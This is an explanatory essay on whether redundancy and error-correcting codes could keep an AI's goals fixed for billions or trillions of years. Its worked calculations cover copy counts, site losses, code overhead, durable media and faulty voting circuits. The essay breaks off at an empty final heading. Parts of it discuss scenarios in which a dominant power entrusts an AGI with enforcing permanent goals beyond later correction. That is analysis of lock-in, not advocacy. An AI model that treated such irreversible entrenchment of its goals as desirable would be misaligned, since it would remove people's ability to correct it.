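# Can error correction and redundant copies keep an AI's goals unchanged for a trillion years?

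## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is an event after which some important feature of that future is far less uncertain than before. Human extinction is one example. Another, which has drawn more interest lately, is the rise of an artificial intelligence (AI), or an institution run by AI systems, that pursues the same goals for so long that the early choice of goals shapes most of later history. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that this is technically possible. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that, with AGI, people could build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Much of the argument depends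 on the engineering claim that goals stored as digital data need not decay, because machines can compare copies and repair errors.

The definition of lock-in above follows that of Finnveden and colleagues, which is based on a drop in uncertainty. Before the event, some feature's long-run outcome is notably uncertain. Afterwards, only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those that an imaginary, very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by whether anyone can still change a civilization's key features. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires deciding who has which options, which is awkward when the agents have been designed to dislike certain changes.

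Others use "lock-in" for a lasting state. *What is Lock-In*, Formation Research's survey of definitions, counts a feature as locked in if it stays the same over a long period within some margin of error. By that standard the Great Wall of China is locked in, even though some of its bricks are probably no longer where the builders put them. Choosing the margin is easy for a wall but much harder for a goal, because it is hard to say how far a goal can shift before it becomes a different goal.

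Goal stability means a high probability that a system keeps pursuing the same goals over a stated period. The period matters because a system could be very stable over a century but unstable over a billion years. Goal stability can lead to lock-in, but it is a narrower idea, because lock-in can also happen without it. For example, if many independent groups set off to colonize space in different directions, global coordination might become permanently impossible, whether or not any group's goals stayed fixed.

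### Why digital storage might change how long goals last

Rulers who wanted permanence have rarely achieved it. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but the old practices gradually returned after his death. The Nazis called their state the "Thousand-Year Reich", and it lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues attribute the instability of past states to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favor new values, and rebellion from within. They think AGI could weaken all of these. AI systems need not age, so a regime led by them would not need successors. An army and police force of loyal AI systems could not defect in a coup. A single power that dominated the world would have no foreign rivals to fear.

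How much death matters is in dispute. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be right, since Caplan's claim is about ideology and Sandberg's is about tenure. But if Sandberg is right, immortality alone may not add much stability, and the other causes of instability would have to be removed too.

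A society can preserve words for millennia by writing them down, but writing captures only a small part of what people think. The people who wrote the Bible did not record enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about a moral dilemma created by a new technology. Digital storage might allow a group to preserve far more than a text, without the slow corruption that comes with handing ideas from one generation to the next.

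### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

The part of the argument that concerns storage comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Complex goals can take the form of data, and the data can include whole minds.
2. Error-correcting codes and repeated computation can remove nearly all small hardware errors.
3. Copies in many distant places can survive any local disaster.
4. So only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action can interrupt an institution that stores its goals, and everything else it needs, in this way.

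The premise about complex goals addresses the problem of low bandwidth. If scientists learn to emulate a human brain on a computer, an institution could keep its founders' minds on file and ask them about new cases. Otherwise, it could use an AGI, which could talk at length with the founders about how to interpret the goals in edge cases and use a huge store of data about the founders to predict what they would have thought. The premise does not cover every goal, because some values include opposition to being locked in and others prescribe ways of making decisions that cannot stay stable for long.

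A hardware error can change a bit, the smallest unit of digital data, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Redundancy means storing or computing the same thing more than once so that one failure does no harm. An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to data so that a limited number of wrong or missing symbols can be restored. The simplest such code is plain repetition, and the chance that random damage changes the majority of copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Better codes need less space. Under certain assumptions, the noisy-channel theorem implies that a sufficiently long message can be stored with as low a chance of error as one likes, using only a small constant multiple of its original space. The theorem gives no method for constructing such a code, but today's best codes come close to the theoretical limit.

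An AI also has to run, and errors can build up over a long calculation. The simplest remedy is to break the calculation into parts, do each part several times on different hardware, and pass on the most common result. The redundancy needed to keep the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a calculation of a trillion operations needs about twice as much redundancy per operation as one of a million.

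Finnveden and colleagues attach two conditions to this argument. The numbers must be discrete, as they are in nearly all present AI systems, and the errors must be at least partly independent. They consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but say it fails for larger ones. For example, if a meteor hits a computer, no error-correcting code inside it will save the data.

That is why the copies have to be far apart. Large accidents are rare and usually easy to notice, because someone sees the earthquake or the machine stops working. The institution can then replace the lost copy from the others. The same approach works for AI systems, equipment and anything else the institution needs to recover, so a disaster would have to strike everywhere at about the same time to be fatal.

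Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly because the dust could block sunlight for years, and an AI civilization with nuclear power or enough stored energy could survive the darkness. Finnveden and colleagues quote an estimate by Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity, or causing a collapse without recovery, this century. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of lasting a million years would be only about 37%, and the chance of lasting a trillion would be practically zero. The argument therefore needs an AI civilization to be far more resilient than ours. That seems plausible to me for dust clouds, but less obvious for hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

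Intelligent action is the other exception. In the paper's scenario, an institution with uncontested military and economic power could afford as many loyal AI systems as it needed to watch for threats. The paper's main uncertainty here is cybersecurity. A hack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralized, and keeping copies far apart doesn't protect them from an attack that travels over a network.

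### What the authors do not claim

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but they mostly leave aside how likely it is. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build one that they could not later change. The strongest version of the claim also requires a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Someone would also have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect a solution given enough time and effort, but they do not predict that the world will take the time.

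The paper also notes that error correction ensures only that a machine stores data and executes programs correctly. It doesn't prevent changes that result from correct processing. Suppose an AI reads a persuasive argument, updates its view of the world, and ends up wanting something else. Every bit is what the program should have produced, so the codes will now protect the new goal as well as they protected the old one. This is goal drift, a change in what a system pursues, whether or not any stored bit has changed. The risk would be smaller if engineers could keep an AI's goals in a separate file that learning never changes. But humans, the only example of general intelligence available when the paper was written, seem to spread their values across many habits of thought. The paper suggests remedies, such as resetting systems to a tested state, and judges it more likely than not that an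 institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid.

They call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and the argument about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could simply stagnate. Over billions or trillions of years it would have to leave Earth, might meet aliens, and could run into physical events that nobody can predict. A trillion years is more than seventy times the present age of the universe. Even so, alien civilizations aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. Both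 judgments are about whether such a society is possible, not whether one will exist.

### Earlier and later versions

Finnveden and colleagues cite an earlier, similar argument, made by Shulman in 2012, about whether civilizations that colonize space could keep their original values. Living things mutate as they reproduce, and selection acts on the mutants, but digital colonists could compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which would make significant mutations many orders of magnitude rarer. In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson had described a very different future, in which colonists vary widely and competition selects among them.

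In 2021 Holden Karnofsky applied the idea to "digital people", minds that run on computers. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a virtual community whose founders program it to reset, along with its inhabitants, to an earlier state if the wrong leader or religion comes to power. That year he also called lock-in one of the weakest points in his wider case that this may be the most important century in history. He admitted that his treatment was thin and relied on Riedel's informal *Value lock-in notes* (2021). He also thought that technology would do less to remove military competition than to remove the other causes of change.

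The 2022 report grew partly out of an unfinished report by Riedel, and Shulman contributed many of its ideas. These texts share people as well as arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The report gave little indication of how much redundancy a given lifetime would need, though Finnveden later estimated that five copies would probably keep a petabyte intact for a billion years.

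William MacAskill restated the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant country, company or alliance that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives the AGI the power to do so. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained network behaves) in several places. Later systems will learn and change, so it periodically reloads the original AGI to check that they still adhere to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. He is not confident that anything like this will happen, but he thinks it likely enough to matter.

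His version extends the storage argument by using the original weights as a standard for judging the behavior of other systems. But error-correcting codes can only guarantee that the weights stay the same. Before the original AGI can judge a world ten thousand years older than the one it knows, someone has to tell it what has happened since, and its judgment may depend on how they tell it.

### Three copies of one bit

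Suppose an AI's goal is a single bit, with 1 for "allow" and 0 for "forbid". Three computers each hold a copy, and the correct value is 1. Once a day a program compares the copies, takes a majority vote, and rewrites any copy that disagrees. Each round is a repair cycle, which engineers call scrubbing. The reference copy is the version the program treats as correct, which here is the majority value.

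Suppose each copy has a probability *p* of 1 in 1,000 of flipping on any given day. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3 in a million. An error like this, which remains after correction, is called a residual error. It is worse than an ordinary error because the program will overwrite any copy that is still correct.

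The daily repair matters as much as the extra copies. With it, the chance of ending with the wrong value after 1,000 days is about 0.3%. If the program voted only once, on the last day, the chance would be about 40%, because each copy would have had 1,000 days to flip.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. Suppose a faulty software update writes a 0 to all three computers on 1 day in 10,000. This is a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw that damages several copies at once. It raises the daily risk from about 3 in a million to about 103 in a million. Adding two computers would cut the risk from independent flips to about 1 in 100 million, but if they received the same update, the total risk would still be about 100 in a million.

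The example also assumes that the repair process can be trusted, meaning all the hardware, software and agents that compare, judge and rewrite the copies. Anyone who controlled this process could change all three bits to 0, and every later vote would return 0.

Finally, the argument assumes that counting wrong bits measures how much the AI's goals have changed. The bit could stay at 1 forever while the AI came to understand "allow" differently. And in a stored mind, which might take up trillions of bits, a few flipped bits could change what the mind wants a great deal or not at all, depending on which bits they were.

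## Calculating the chance that stored data is corrupted

In the three-computer example, the daily vote had about a 3 in a million chance of going wrong. That is low enough for 1,000 days, but over the 365 trillion days in a trillion years, the same three computers would settle on the wrong value about a billion times. The claim about trillions of years therefore depends on how far extra storage can reduce the daily risk, and how much storage that would take.

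### The failure budget

A failure budget is the total probability of failure that someone will accept over the whole period. Suppose it is 1% over a trillion years. The hazard rate is the probability of failure per unit of time, given no failure so far. If this rate is a constant *h*, the chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*hT*), and the chance of failing is approximately *hT* when *hT* is small. So *h* can be at most about 0.01 ÷ 10¹², which is 1 in 10¹⁴ per year, or 2.7 in 10¹⁷ per day.

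For comparison, Ord's estimate for natural disasters (1 in 10,000 per century) is about 1 in a million per year. The budget is a hundred million times stricter, and it has to cover every kind of failure, so flipped bits can use only part of it.

### Flipped bits

In November 2022 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, posting as trammell, pointed out that with any fixed amount of redundancy, data probably won't survive a long enough period. The commenter asked how much longer a petabyte of data would have to become to get the chance of an error over a billion years below 1%. Finnveden replied a month later with the estimate that five copies would be enough for a billion years.

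A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is ample space for an AI's goal, since an entire model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a petabyte could hold 500 such models.

Finnveden assumed that the institution keeps the data on hardware that it uses and services regularly, and that each bit has a probability *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any given day. Repair works as in the three-computer example, with *N* copies of every bit and a daily majority vote. With a single copy, voting can't correct a flip, and the chance that a given bit goes a billion years without flipping is only 0.4%.

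With more copies the calculation is as follows. Let *N* be an odd number, 2*k* + 1. The vote goes wrong if at least *k* + 1 copies flip on the same day. Any particular set of *k* + 1 copies all flip with probability *p*^(*k*+1), and the number of such sets is C(*N*, *k*+1), the number of ways to choose *k* + 1 things from *N*. So the chance of a wrong vote on one bit on one day is approximately

C(*N*, *k*+1) × *p*^(*k*+1).

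The exact formula, an exercise in MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), also adds the probabilities that more than *k* + 1 copies flip. At this value of *p*, each further term is at least 60 billion times smaller than the one before, so the approximation's error is negligible.

For three copies the formula gives 3*p*², for five 10*p*³, and for seven 35*p*⁴. Multiplying by the number of bits and the number of days gives the expected number of residual errors in the petabyte:

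| Copies of each bit | Chance of a wrong vote, per bit per day | Expected errors in a billion years | Expected errors in a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 × 10⁻²² | 2 million | 2 billion |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻³² | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

When the expected number of wrong bits is far below one, it roughly equals the probability of any error. Over a billion years, three copies of a petabyte leave about two million wrong bits, while five copies keep all the data intact with a probability of 99.99%. Finnveden therefore concludes that five petabytes of storage are enough to preserve one petabyte of data.

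Finnveden's calculation stopped at a billion years. Over a trillion years, five copies have about a 9% chance of at least one error, which exceeds the risk budget. Six copies could produce a tie, so the next option is seven, which have a chance of about 5 in 10¹². Going from five to seven cuts the risk by a factor of about 19 billion, although a factor of ten would have been enough to meet the budget.

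### Lost sites

To cover larger accidents, Finnveden added a second layer, in which several sites on Earth each store the whole protected petabyte. Finnveden assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, or about one loss every three years, but thought this rate too high for a careful operator. The estimate also assumes that somebody notices each loss at once and replaces the copy within a day.

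Unlike a flipped bit, a lost site is known to be missing. Engineers call this an erasure. A single good copy is enough to restore the data without a majority vote, so the data disappear only if every site fails on the same day. With five sites, the chance of that is 0.001⁵, or 1 in 10¹⁵, per day, which gives a 99.96% chance of survival over a billion years.

Over a trillion years, data stored at the same five sites has only about a 69% chance of surviving. Adding a sixth site brings the risk of loss back down to about 0.04%. Each added site cuts the daily risk by a factor of a thousand, which exactly offsets a storage period a thousand times longer.

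The total number of copies is the number of sites multiplied by the number of copies at each. For a billion years, Finnveden needed five copies at each of five sites, or 25 petabytes in all. For a trillion years, the same method needs seven copies at each of six sites, or 42 petabytes. Each site needs some way to correct its own flipped bits, though this doesn't require seven copies. An unprotected petabyte would collect about 120,000 flipped bits a day at Finnveden's rate, and on the rare day when only one site is left, there is no other site to check its data against.

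### Why codes beat copying

Copying is a wasteful way to protect data because each extra bit protects only one bit of the original. A check that covers several bits at once can protect the same data with fewer extra bits. The standard small example is the Hamming code, which MacKay describes with three overlapping circles. It adds three check bits to four data bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first check bit makes the total number of 1s among itself, *a*, *b* and *c* even. The second does the same for *b*, *c* and *d*, and the third for *a*, *c* and *d*.

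If *b* flips, the first and second checks fail because they include *b*, and the third still holds. No other single flip produces that pattern. The three checks have eight possible results. One means that nothing is wrong, and each of the other seven points to a different bit. This scheme can therefore repair any single flip among the seven stored bits, using 1.75 times the original space instead of the three times that triplicate copies need.

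The Hamming code is slightly less reliable than storing each bit in triplicate. It fails when two bits in the same block flip, which happens with a probability of about 21*p*² for each block of four data bits. Four bits stored in triplicate fail with a probability of about 12*p*².

The advantage of good codes over repetition grows with block length. MacKay imagines disk drives that get 10% of their bits wrong. Storing three copies on three such drives lowers the error rate to about 3%. To reach 1 in 10¹⁵, which MacKay takes as the standard for a commercial drive, repetition needs about sixty drives. In principle, a good code needs only two, even if the target is 1 in 10²⁴.

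That follows from the noisy-channel theorem, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, stated for messages sent over an unreliable line. A disk can count as such a line, because writing a file and reading it later amounts to sending it through time. If each bit flips with probability *f*, the theorem gives the channel a capacity of

*C* = 1 − H(*f*), where H(*f*) = *f* log₂(1/*f*) + (1 − *f*) log₂(1/(1 − *f*)).

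At any rate below the capacity *C* (measured in data bits per stored bit), codes with long enough blocks can make the chance of error as small as one likes. No code can do this at a rate above *C*. For *f* = 0.1 the capacity is about 0.53, so a rate of one half is possible, which means using two drives to store one drive's worth of data.

A counting argument roughly explains the formula. In a long block of *n* bits, the fraction that flip is almost always close to *f*, just as a long run of coin tosses is almost always close to half heads. There are about 2^(*n*H(*f*)) ways to place that many flips. To undo them, the check bits must carry enough information to tell these patterns apart, which takes about *n*H(*f*) bits and leaves the rest of the block for data. Short blocks do worse because the fraction of flipped bits is more often well above *f*.

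At Finnveden's rate of *f* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, the theoretical overhead H(*f*) is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a perfect code could repair one day's flips in a petabyte with about half a megabyte of extra data.

Reaching that limit would mean treating the whole petabyte as one block, which would be impractical to decode every day. But an ordinary code gets most of the benefit. BCH codes, a family that generalizes Hamming's, can correct any four flips in a block of 4,096 data bits with 52 check bits, an overhead of 1.3%. Such a block fails only if five or more of its bits flip in a day. The chance of this happening anywhere in the petabyte over a trillion years is about 5 in 10¹². Keeping seven full copies gives almost the same chance of failure.

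### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that noise corrupts each bit independently at a known rate. Finnveden and colleagues give a version for noise with some memory, in which the noise affecting a bit may depend on a fixed number of the bits before it.

The theorem also doesn't specify how long the blocks must be. Shannon's proof uses ever longer blocks, and MacKay acknowledges that the two-drive trick might need a block bigger than the drive, in which case it would work only with larger drives. The theorem assumes a decoder that makes no mistakes and has all the computing power it needs.

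For a very long-lived archive, the most important condition is that the theorem describes a single pass through the channel. If someone writes the petabyte and leaves it alone for a billion years, *f* is the chance that a bit is wrong at the end. By then each bit has flipped five or six times on average and is right with a probability of 50.001%. The capacity is not quite zero, but even a perfect code would need more than four billion petabytes. Over a trillion years, no amount of storage on Earth would be enough. (A real disk left alone would fail long before then, which is a separate problem.) Coding is useful here only in combination with repair. With daily repair, each day is a new pass through the channel, and few bits flip in that time.

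### A code spread over sixteen sites

Codes can also replace the six full copies at separate sites. Suppose the institution cuts the petabyte into ten equal pieces and computes six more of the same size, so that any ten of the sixteen are enough to rebuild the whole. It then stores each piece at a different site.

The usual way to do this is with a Reed–Solomon code. Suppose the data are the numbers 3 and 5. Plotted at positions 1 and 2, they determine a straight line, which has the values 7 and 9 at positions 3 and 4. If all four numbers are stored in separate places, any two are enough to recover the line and the other two numbers. Ten numbers determine a curve instead (a polynomial of degree at most nine), and the sixteen sites each store one point on it. In practice the arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers, so each extra value takes up no more space than an original one.

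The data are lost only if seven or more of the sixteen sites fail on the same day. If each site has Finnveden's 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance of losing the data that day is about C(16, 7) × 0.001⁷, or 11,440 × 10⁻²¹, which is 1.1 in 10¹⁷. Over a trillion years, the chance is about 0.4%, which is within the 1% budget. Adding a seventeenth site lowers it to about 0.001%. Six full copies are safer than the sixteen sites, at 0.04%, but they take up six times the original storage instead of 1.6 times.

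With a BCH code inside each site to catch flipped bits, the whole scheme needs about 1.62 petabytes. Plain copying needs 42.

The code has drawbacks compared with keeping six full copies. To rebuild one lost piece, the institution must read ten others, so it moves ten times as much data as it restores. It also has more sites to maintain, and loses one about every two months instead of every five or six. What worries me most is that the code saves storage by relying more heavily on the sites not failing together. Six full copies survive any event that leaves one site intact, but the code fails if a single event destroys seven of the sixteen sites.

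### Redundancy grows with the logarithm of time

The jump from a billion years to a trillion cost two more copies of each bit and one more site. This is an instance of a general rule. MacKay gives a rough approximation for the chance that a vote among *N* copies goes wrong, which for small *p* is (4*p*)^(*N*/2). For *B* bits, *T* days and a failure budget of ε, the number of copies needed is then about

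*N* ≈ 2 ln(*BT*/ε) ÷ ln(1/4*p*).

For a petabyte stored for a trillion years with a 1% allowed chance of corruption, the formula gives 6.4 copies, which rounds up to seven. The formula uses the logarithm of *T*, so making the period a thousand times longer adds only about 0.6 of a copy. Storing a thousand times as much data also adds about 0.6. Making the allowed chance of corruption a thousand times smaller has the same effect, so the choice of 1% makes little difference to the number of copies.

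No repair method can avoid this slow growth, even for a single bit. *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications* (2021) proves that at most a fraction 1 − (4*p* − 4*p*²)^*n* of the information can pass through a layer of *n* unreliable binary components that fail independently. The paper is about neural networks, but it notes that the proof also covers noisy circuits, and a memory with daily repair has the same structure if each day counts as one layer. The loss compounds, so *n* stored bits can preserve one bit of information for at most roughly (1/4*p*)^*n* days, whatever the repair rule. At Finnveden's rate, that is 46 million years for one stored bit and about 8 × 10¹⁷ years for two. Two copies can't actually last that long, because when they disagree there is no way to tell which is right, but the limit has the same exponential form as the majority-vote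 formula. The redundancy needed to protect a bit must therefore grow at least as fast as the logarithm of time, and it need not grow faster.

No finite memory of this kind lasts forever, because any fixed design has a hazard rate above zero and will eventually fail. Formation Research, which accepts the argument of *AGI and Lock-in*, therefore goes too far when it writes that a digital entity could keep its control "in its exact state without error in perpetuity".

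Large bodies of data are even easier to protect, because a good code can lengthen its blocks while keeping the ratio of stored bits to data bits fixed. *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise* (Tanabe, 2026) analyzes a memory under constant independent noise, with a limit on how fast repair can act. The memory's capacity, the maximum number of data bits per stored bit, depends only on the ratio of the repair rate to the noise rate. If repair is ten times as fast as the noise, the capacity is 0.59. At a fixed density below capacity, the retention time can grow exponentially with the size of the memory. The memory can also be divided into separately repaired blocks. For the retention time to grow as any fixed power of the memory's size, the blocks need to grow only with the logarithm of that size.

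One of Tanabe's examples is a memory of about a million bits, half of them data, in 128 blocks, with repair a hundred times as fast as the noise. The chance of losing the message is at most about 1 in 10 million over the time an average bit would take to flip a million times. At Finnveden's rate of about one flip per bit every 180 million years, that is about 190 trillion years, and a wrong bit could wait nearly two million years for repair. Random flips therefore require repair far less often than daily. Tanabe's result shows only that a suitable code exists. It leaves out the hardware and energy a decoder would need, which Tanabe says might be large.

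Tanabe's simulations also show that the risk has to be added up over every repair cycle, because a test that reads the memory only once, at the end, can miss most of the errors. A single reading of a 40-bit code holding 20 bits of data is correct 99.92% of the time, but the chance that the code holds the same message throughout the average time a bit takes to flip is only 69%. For a 16-bit code, the two figures are 98.84% and 5.6%.

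These calculations leave out errors in the voting itself, which Finnveden assumed were negligible. Such errors may be manageable in theory. *Performance of LDPC Codes Under Faulty Iterative Decoding* (2008) reports that Taylor, who began the study of storage "built entirely from unreliable components", and others showed that such storage can tolerate some noise in the correcting circuits with a fixed amount of redundancy.

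### How much the input numbers matter

Finnveden took the flip rate used for these results, 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ per byte per month, from an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The rate is for RAM, a computer's working memory, which Finnveden expected to be more volatile than long-term storage such as solid-state drives.

The result depends little on the assumed error rate. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, seven copies would still have only about a 0.05% chance of an error over a trillion years. If it were a thousand times higher, seven copies would fail, but nine would bring the risk below 1 in a million. Measured error rates for memory differ by orders of magnitude, and an institution that was unsure of the rate could add two more copies.

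The figure for lost sites is less certain because it is Finnveden's guess, and the results are more sensitive to it. If the chance of loss were 1% per day instead of 0.1%, six full copies would almost certainly fail at some point in a trillion years, but nine would be enough. The code that needs any ten pieces would need twenty sites instead of sixteen, which is still only twice the original storage.

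None of these figures include common-cause failures. If an event that destroyed every site had a 1 in a billion chance of happening each year, it would almost certainly happen within a trillion years.

### Whether the storage would be worth its cost

In response to Finnveden's estimate, trammell asked if a civilization or value system that uses 96% of its storage for redundancy (24 petabytes out of every 25) wouldn't be weaker than its rivals. Even a single power with no rivals might accept some risk of drift in exchange for, say, ten times the usable storage. The commenter added that 25 was a cautious figure in some ways but covered only the first billion years.

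Finnveden replied that the size of the handicap depends on how much data needs this treatment. Using 25 times as many bits for everything a civilization handles would be a serious handicap, but doing so for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take few resources. Finnveden also questioned whether stability reduces competitive strength. Cancer doesn't make people fitter, and random errors might split a future civilization into squabbling factions that a united enemy could conquer, rather than slowly change its values. If so, even a civilization that didn't care about drift would want to prevent the errors.

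Finnveden expected the power without rivals to have vast resources whatever it did. If its values are easy to satisfy, it can devote many of those resources to avoiding small risks of disaster. If its values are insatiable, most of the resources it wants are out in space and will take a very long time to reach, so it has strong reasons to ensure its successors still want the same things. Finnveden allowed for exceptions, such as a power that cares less about the future simply because it is the future, or one that doesn't mind the most likely kinds of drift.

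The 96% comes from copying, though, and an institution could avoid it by using error-correcting codes. With codes, protecting a petabyte of data for a trillion years takes 1.62 petabytes of storage, about 38% of which is redundancy. I think this mostly answers the objection for data at rest.

A compact code for stored data does less for running minds, because it does not by itself protect a calculation in progress. Finnveden's scheme has the computer take a majority vote whenever it uses a bit. An institution that wanted its decision-makers to think reliably, as well as be stored safely, would still have to run many of their calculations several times.

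## Choosing media and a repair schedule when the repair equipment also fails

The calculations so far assumed ordinary computer memory and a repair program that almost never made a mistake. An institution might instead store its data in a medium so durable that it needs no repair. If it relies on repairing ordinary hardware, it has to allow for faults in the repair equipment.

### Media that nobody repairs

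Finnveden's estimate excluded data written once and then left alone, because error-correcting codes can't help once a whole hard drive has lost its magnetism. Such data need a material that hardly ages. In *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013) tested one candidate, tungsten lines less than 100 nanometres wide inside silicon nitride. They wanted it to last between a million and a billion years.

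Their calculation treats each bit as sitting in one of two low-energy states, with a barrier between them that heat occasionally pushes it across. By the Arrhenius law, the chance that the bit has switched after a time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/τ), where

τ = (1/ν) × e^(Δ*E*/θ).

Here Δ*E* is the height of the barrier and ν is how often the bit gets a chance to cross it, about a billion times a second in magnetic particles. The thermal energy θ is proportional to absolute temperature and is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. If a code can repair a fraction α of the bits, the barrier must be at least θ × ln(ν*t*/α).

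With α at 1 in 100,000, the barrier must be 63θ for a million years and 70θ (1.8 electronvolts) for a billion, which de Vries and colleagues consider well within reach of today's technology. For a trillion years, the formula gives 77θ. So the barrier, like the number of copies, needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. Computer memory left alone for a billion years would hold almost no information, but a medium with a 70θ barrier would have so few wrong bits that a modest code could repair them all in one pass.

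Engineers test how long data will last by heating the storage material, because a higher temperature raises θ, which shortens τ exponentially. According to de Vries and colleagues, if fewer than one bit in a million fails during an hour at 188 °C, the data should last a million years at 27 °C. The same test for a billion years requires 236 °C, and extending their formula to a trillion years gives about 285 °C.

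The tungsten lines showed no visible damage under an electron microscope after an hour at 200 °C. They also survived an hour at 575 °C. The formula converts that result to a lifetime of 9 × 10²⁹ years, which de Vries and colleagues call "highly unlikely".

The formula, however, describes only one process with one barrier. Heating from 27 °C to 200 °C speeds up a process with a barrier of 1.8 electronvolts about a hundred billion times, so one hour in the oven represents 13 million years. A process with a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts speeds up only about 1,200 times, so the same hour represents seven weeks. A sample can therefore pass the test and still lose its data to a slow process that heat accelerates much less. Decay could also happen in a series of small steps, each with a lower barrier, and the data could then disappear much sooner than the formula predicts.

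The heat did damage the samples in other ways. After four hours at 650 °C, whiskers of tungsten and oxygen grew out of the sample, probably because the top layer had cracked and let air in. A second sample held QR codes, the square barcodes that phones read. Fewer were readable after each hotter test. The tungsten was still there, but cracks had changed the colors in the image, which kept the software from reading some of the codes. One damaged code became readable again after the researchers repaired its corner markers by hand.

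A hot test can underestimate how long data would last in the cold, because energy barriers usually fall as temperature rises. But it can also overestimate it, because heating doesn't simulate erosion, theft or meteor impacts.

The newest results are for glass. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* describes using very short laser pulses to write hundreds of layers of data into two millimetres of borosilicate, the glass in kitchen cookware. Accelerated ageing tests and an optical method for detecting ageing in the written marks suggest that the data would last at least 10,000 years. The research phase is over, and the slide deck *Project Silica* (March 2026) names the laser as the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

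A trillion years is a hundred million times the lifetime of an archive that lasts ten thousand years, and somebody would have to copy the data at the end of each lifetime. Even a disk that lasted the whole period would have to be kept somewhere safe, because the Sun will become a red giant in roughly five billion years. De Vries and colleagues left out a reading device because it would have to last as long as the disk. An AI stored on such a disk could not pursue a goal until someone built a computer to run it, so the goal stability described in *AGI and Lock-in* requires maintained machines in any case.

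### Voting circuits that make mistakes

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine made of unreliable parts could work reliably. In a simple example, three copies of a bit are each wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. A circuit reads all three and outputs the majority value, but with probability *f* it malfunctions and outputs the opposite.

As in the three-computer example, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³. Call this *m*. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the circuit works, which has probability *m*(1 − *f*), or if the majority is right and the circuit fails, which has probability (1 − *m*)*f*. The new error rate is the sum of the two:

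*e*′ = *f* + (1 − 2*f*)(3*e*² − 2*e*³).

Now let the outputs become the inputs to another round of voting, and so on. To find where the error rate settles, subtract *e* from both sides and factor:

*e*′ − *e* = (1 − 2*e*) × [(1 − 2*f*)*e*² − (1 − 2*f*)*e* + *f*].

The right side is zero at *e* = 1/2, where each copy is no better than a coin toss and the data are gone. For the error rate to settle anywhere lower, the expression in square brackets must have two real roots. That requires (1 − 2*f*)² > 4*f*(1 − 2*f*), which simplifies to *f* < 1/6. Any error rate that starts below one half then moves towards the smaller root,

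*e** = ½ × [1 − √((1 − 6*f*)/(1 − 2*f*))],

which is about *f* + 3*f*² when *f* is small.

If the circuits fail 10% of the time, for example, the error rate settles at 14.6%, and most copies in a large group still show the right value. If the circuits fail 20% of the time and the copies start out perfect, the error rate after successive votes is 20%, 26%, 30%, 33% and 35%, and it keeps rising towards 50%.

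The limit of 1/6 applies to votes among three inputs. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends the derivation to any odd number of inputs. The limit is about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven, and it approaches 50% as the number grows. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) puts the limit for gates with only two inputs lower, at (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. That result is for formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds only one other. Working chips fail at rates far below all of these limits.

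### Keeping the inputs independent

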